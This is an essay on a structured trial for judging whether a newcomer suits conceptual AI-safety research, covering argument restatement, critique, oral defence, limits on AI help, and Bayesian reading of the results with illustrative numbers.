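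| Attempt an extension | 12 | Failed attempts, and where each idea came from |
| Revise after criticism | 6 | Who suggested each change |
| Defend the piece aloud | 2 | A recording, or the judge's notes |

The argument should have a living author or active defenders who can confirm whether the restatement is right. It should also be new or obscure enough to have few published replies. The counting argument would now be a poor choice, because a newcomer can look up what Belrose, Pope, Hubinger and Carlsmith said about it, and language models have probably been trained on the whole exchange.

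For the restatement, the writer reads the argument, closes it and writes about 500 words without AI. They can then reopen the source and correct what they wrote, but should keep both versions. Someone who holds the view then says whether they would accept the corrected version as a statement of their own view, as in an ideological Turing test. If they wouldn't, the writer gets one more attempt.

In the critique, the writer should make one main objection in about 1,000 words, name the premise or step it attacks, and give the best reply to it they can think of. The extension can be short, but the judge mustn't suggest a topic for it. The judge then comments on both pieces. The writer doesn't have to accept the comments, and a good reason for rejecting one counts as much as a good correction.

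The judge could mark the critique with the rubric from Cooper and colleagues, which covers how central the disputed point is, how strong the objection is, how many of its claims are correct, how clear it is, and how much of the text adds nothing. They advise multiplying the scores for centrality and strength, because raters split the credit between them differently. For one critique of an argument about voting, one rater gave 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave 0.50 and 0.55. Their overall marks were closer, at 0.35 and 0.27.

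A detailed rubric may also make judges more reliable. Agreement with the experts had a ceiling of 0.85, which by the square-root rule suggests that their ratings had a reliability of about 0.72, compared with 0.34 for a single journal reviewer. But these experts were a small group who discussed their large disagreements, and most of the texts they rated were probably much shorter than a trial essay.

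The final conversation should last about 45 minutes. The judge picks several sentences and asks why the writer believes them. The judge also changes one premise and asks what follows, and raises an objection the writer hasn't seen. Writers should have time to think in silence, since some good researchers speak slowly. If the judge doesn't know the writer, they should meet in person, because on a video call the writer could read out an AI's answers.

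This conversation shows when someone doesn't understand their own essay, but not when they have studied an AI-written essay until they can answer any question about it. Their answers would then show that they can understand an argument, but they could still be unable to come up with one.

Applicants to one track of the MATS Residency have to say what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop their project. A newcomer should do the same before starting, when they don't yet have a disappointing result to explain away. Reasonable rules might be:

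- Each step ends when its hours run out, whether or not the work is finished. If no extension has appeared after 12 hours, the writer records that and moves on.
- If the person checking the restatement hasn't replied in two weeks, the writer asks someone else.
- If the checker rejects the second attempt as well, the writer starts again with another argument. If that fails too, the trial ends with a weak result.
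- A result is strong only if the checker accepted the restatement, the judge learned something from the critique or extension, and the writer could defend it aloud.
- The writer will do two trials at most before deciding, and will count both.

### Where AI help does no harm

AI help is harmless when it affects something the trial isn't meant to measure. A writer can use AI to find papers, explain a source's mathematical notation, transcribe dictated notes, format references or correct grammar, but should check any facts it supplies, as Tremlett and Francis recommend for forum posts. AI help does harm when it supplies a missing step, an objection, an example or an idea for the extension.

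Rules written for other purposes can therefore be a bad guide. The *Policy on AI Use* of Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a scholarship programme at Stanford, lets applicants use AI to brainstorm but not to draft. That may suit an essay about an applicant's life. In a trial of conceptual research, though, brainstorming with AI does more damage than using it to tidy a paragraph, because the judge most needs to see the candidate's own ideas.

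The EA Forum also recommends asking a model for feedback on a draft. In a trial, the writer should do this only after saving the unaided critique and extension, and should list the model as a contributor, as they would a mentor.

After the critique, the trial could include an optional two-hour exercise in judging AI-written objections. The writer asks a model for five objections to the same argument, ranks them and explains what is wrong with the worst. The judge ranks them separately, and the two compare lists. Some of the objections should be bad, because approving five good ones wouldn't show much about the writer's judgement. Supervising AI research also requires judging objections, so this skill may stay useful even if models take over most of the writing.

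### Reading the result

Suppose that 10% of newcomers are suited to conceptual research, meaning that they could do it well if they kept at it. Suppose also that 60% of suited people get a strong result in the trial, compared with 20% of unsuited people. All the numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000 newcomers, we would see:

| | Strong result | Weak result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
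| Suited | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Unsuited | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Chance that someone in this column is suited | 25% | about 5% | 10% |

A strong result raises the chance that someone is suited to conceptual research from 10% to 25%, so three out of four people with strong results are still unsuited. A weak result halves the chance to about 5%. Neither result would justify a decision about a whole career, though a strong one would justify another trial.

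AI drafting matters because it changes the two percentages. If the writer or the judge can't keep AI out of the trial, the results might look like this:

| | Suited people with a strong result | Unsuited people with a strong result | Chance of being suited after a strong result | After a weak result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| AI mostly helps unsuited people | 70% | 50% | 13% | 6% |
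| AI mostly helps suited people | 90% | 25% | 29% | 1% |

The second row resembles what happened on Freelancer.com, and a strong result in that case would have little value. The third row is the possibility Cowgill raises. Nobody knows which row better describes conceptual essays, and that is a good reason to run the trial without AI.

A second trial can add a lot if it is independent of the first, with a different subject and a different judge. Each strong result then triples the odds that the person is suited, because suited people are three times as likely as unsuited people to get one. The first strong result raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and the second raises them to 9:9, or a 50% chance. Two weak results lower the chance to just under 3%, and one of each leaves it at about 14%.

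A second piece on the same subject for the same judge adds much less evidence. An unsuited person may have got a strong result the first time because they had studied the subject at university or because the judge shares their views, and either advantage would remain the second time. Suppose that, among people whose first result was strong, 90% of the suited and 70% of the unsuited get another strong result. A second strong result then raises the chance that the person is suited from 25% to only 30%.

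In that case a weak second result would be more informative than a strong one, because it would lower the chance from 25% to 10%. A newcomer who wants to know whether the first success was a fluke should still change both the subject and the judge.

People can also fool themselves by repeating the trial until it goes well. In four independent attempts, 59% of unsuited people would get at least one strong result, as would 97% of suited people. Someone who remembers only their best attempt might put their chance of being suited at 25%, but the chance given at least one strong result in four is only about 15%. If the other three results were weak, it is 4%.

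### Enjoyment and persistence

Someone can do well in the trial and dislike every hour of it, so the judge can't tell from their performance whether they would keep going.

To track how much they enjoy the work, the writer can note after each session how long they planned to work, how long they worked, and how much they would like to do it again tomorrow. They should write this down before they see any feedback, because praise can make a dull week seem enjoyable in retrospect. It also helps to keep separate notes for each step, because a writer who looked forward to restating the argument but kept putting off extending it may prefer explaining other people's work to doing research.

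Karnofsky's first milestone is producing writing at all, which is harder to judge by word count now that an AI system can write any amount of text. How many hours someone worked unaided is a better guide, especially if nobody was waiting for the result. MATS fellows get $1,600 a week and at least an hour a week with their mentor, so their persistence shows less about how they would manage on their own.

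Suppose one newcomer has a 25% chance of being suited to the work, but thinks they have only a 40% chance of sticking with it long enough to succeed. Another had mixed results and has a 14% chance of being suited, but a 90% chance of sticking with it. If ability and persistence are unrelated, the first has a 10% chance of doing good research and the second about 13%, so the second is a slightly better bet despite having weaker results.

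Enjoyment and ability are probably related, since people tend to enjoy what they are good at. But people also enjoy a new subject more in the first few weeks, and someone who fits the trial around a demanding job may hate it for reasons unrelated to research. If the notes from a second trial on a different subject show the same pattern, the writer can trust it more.
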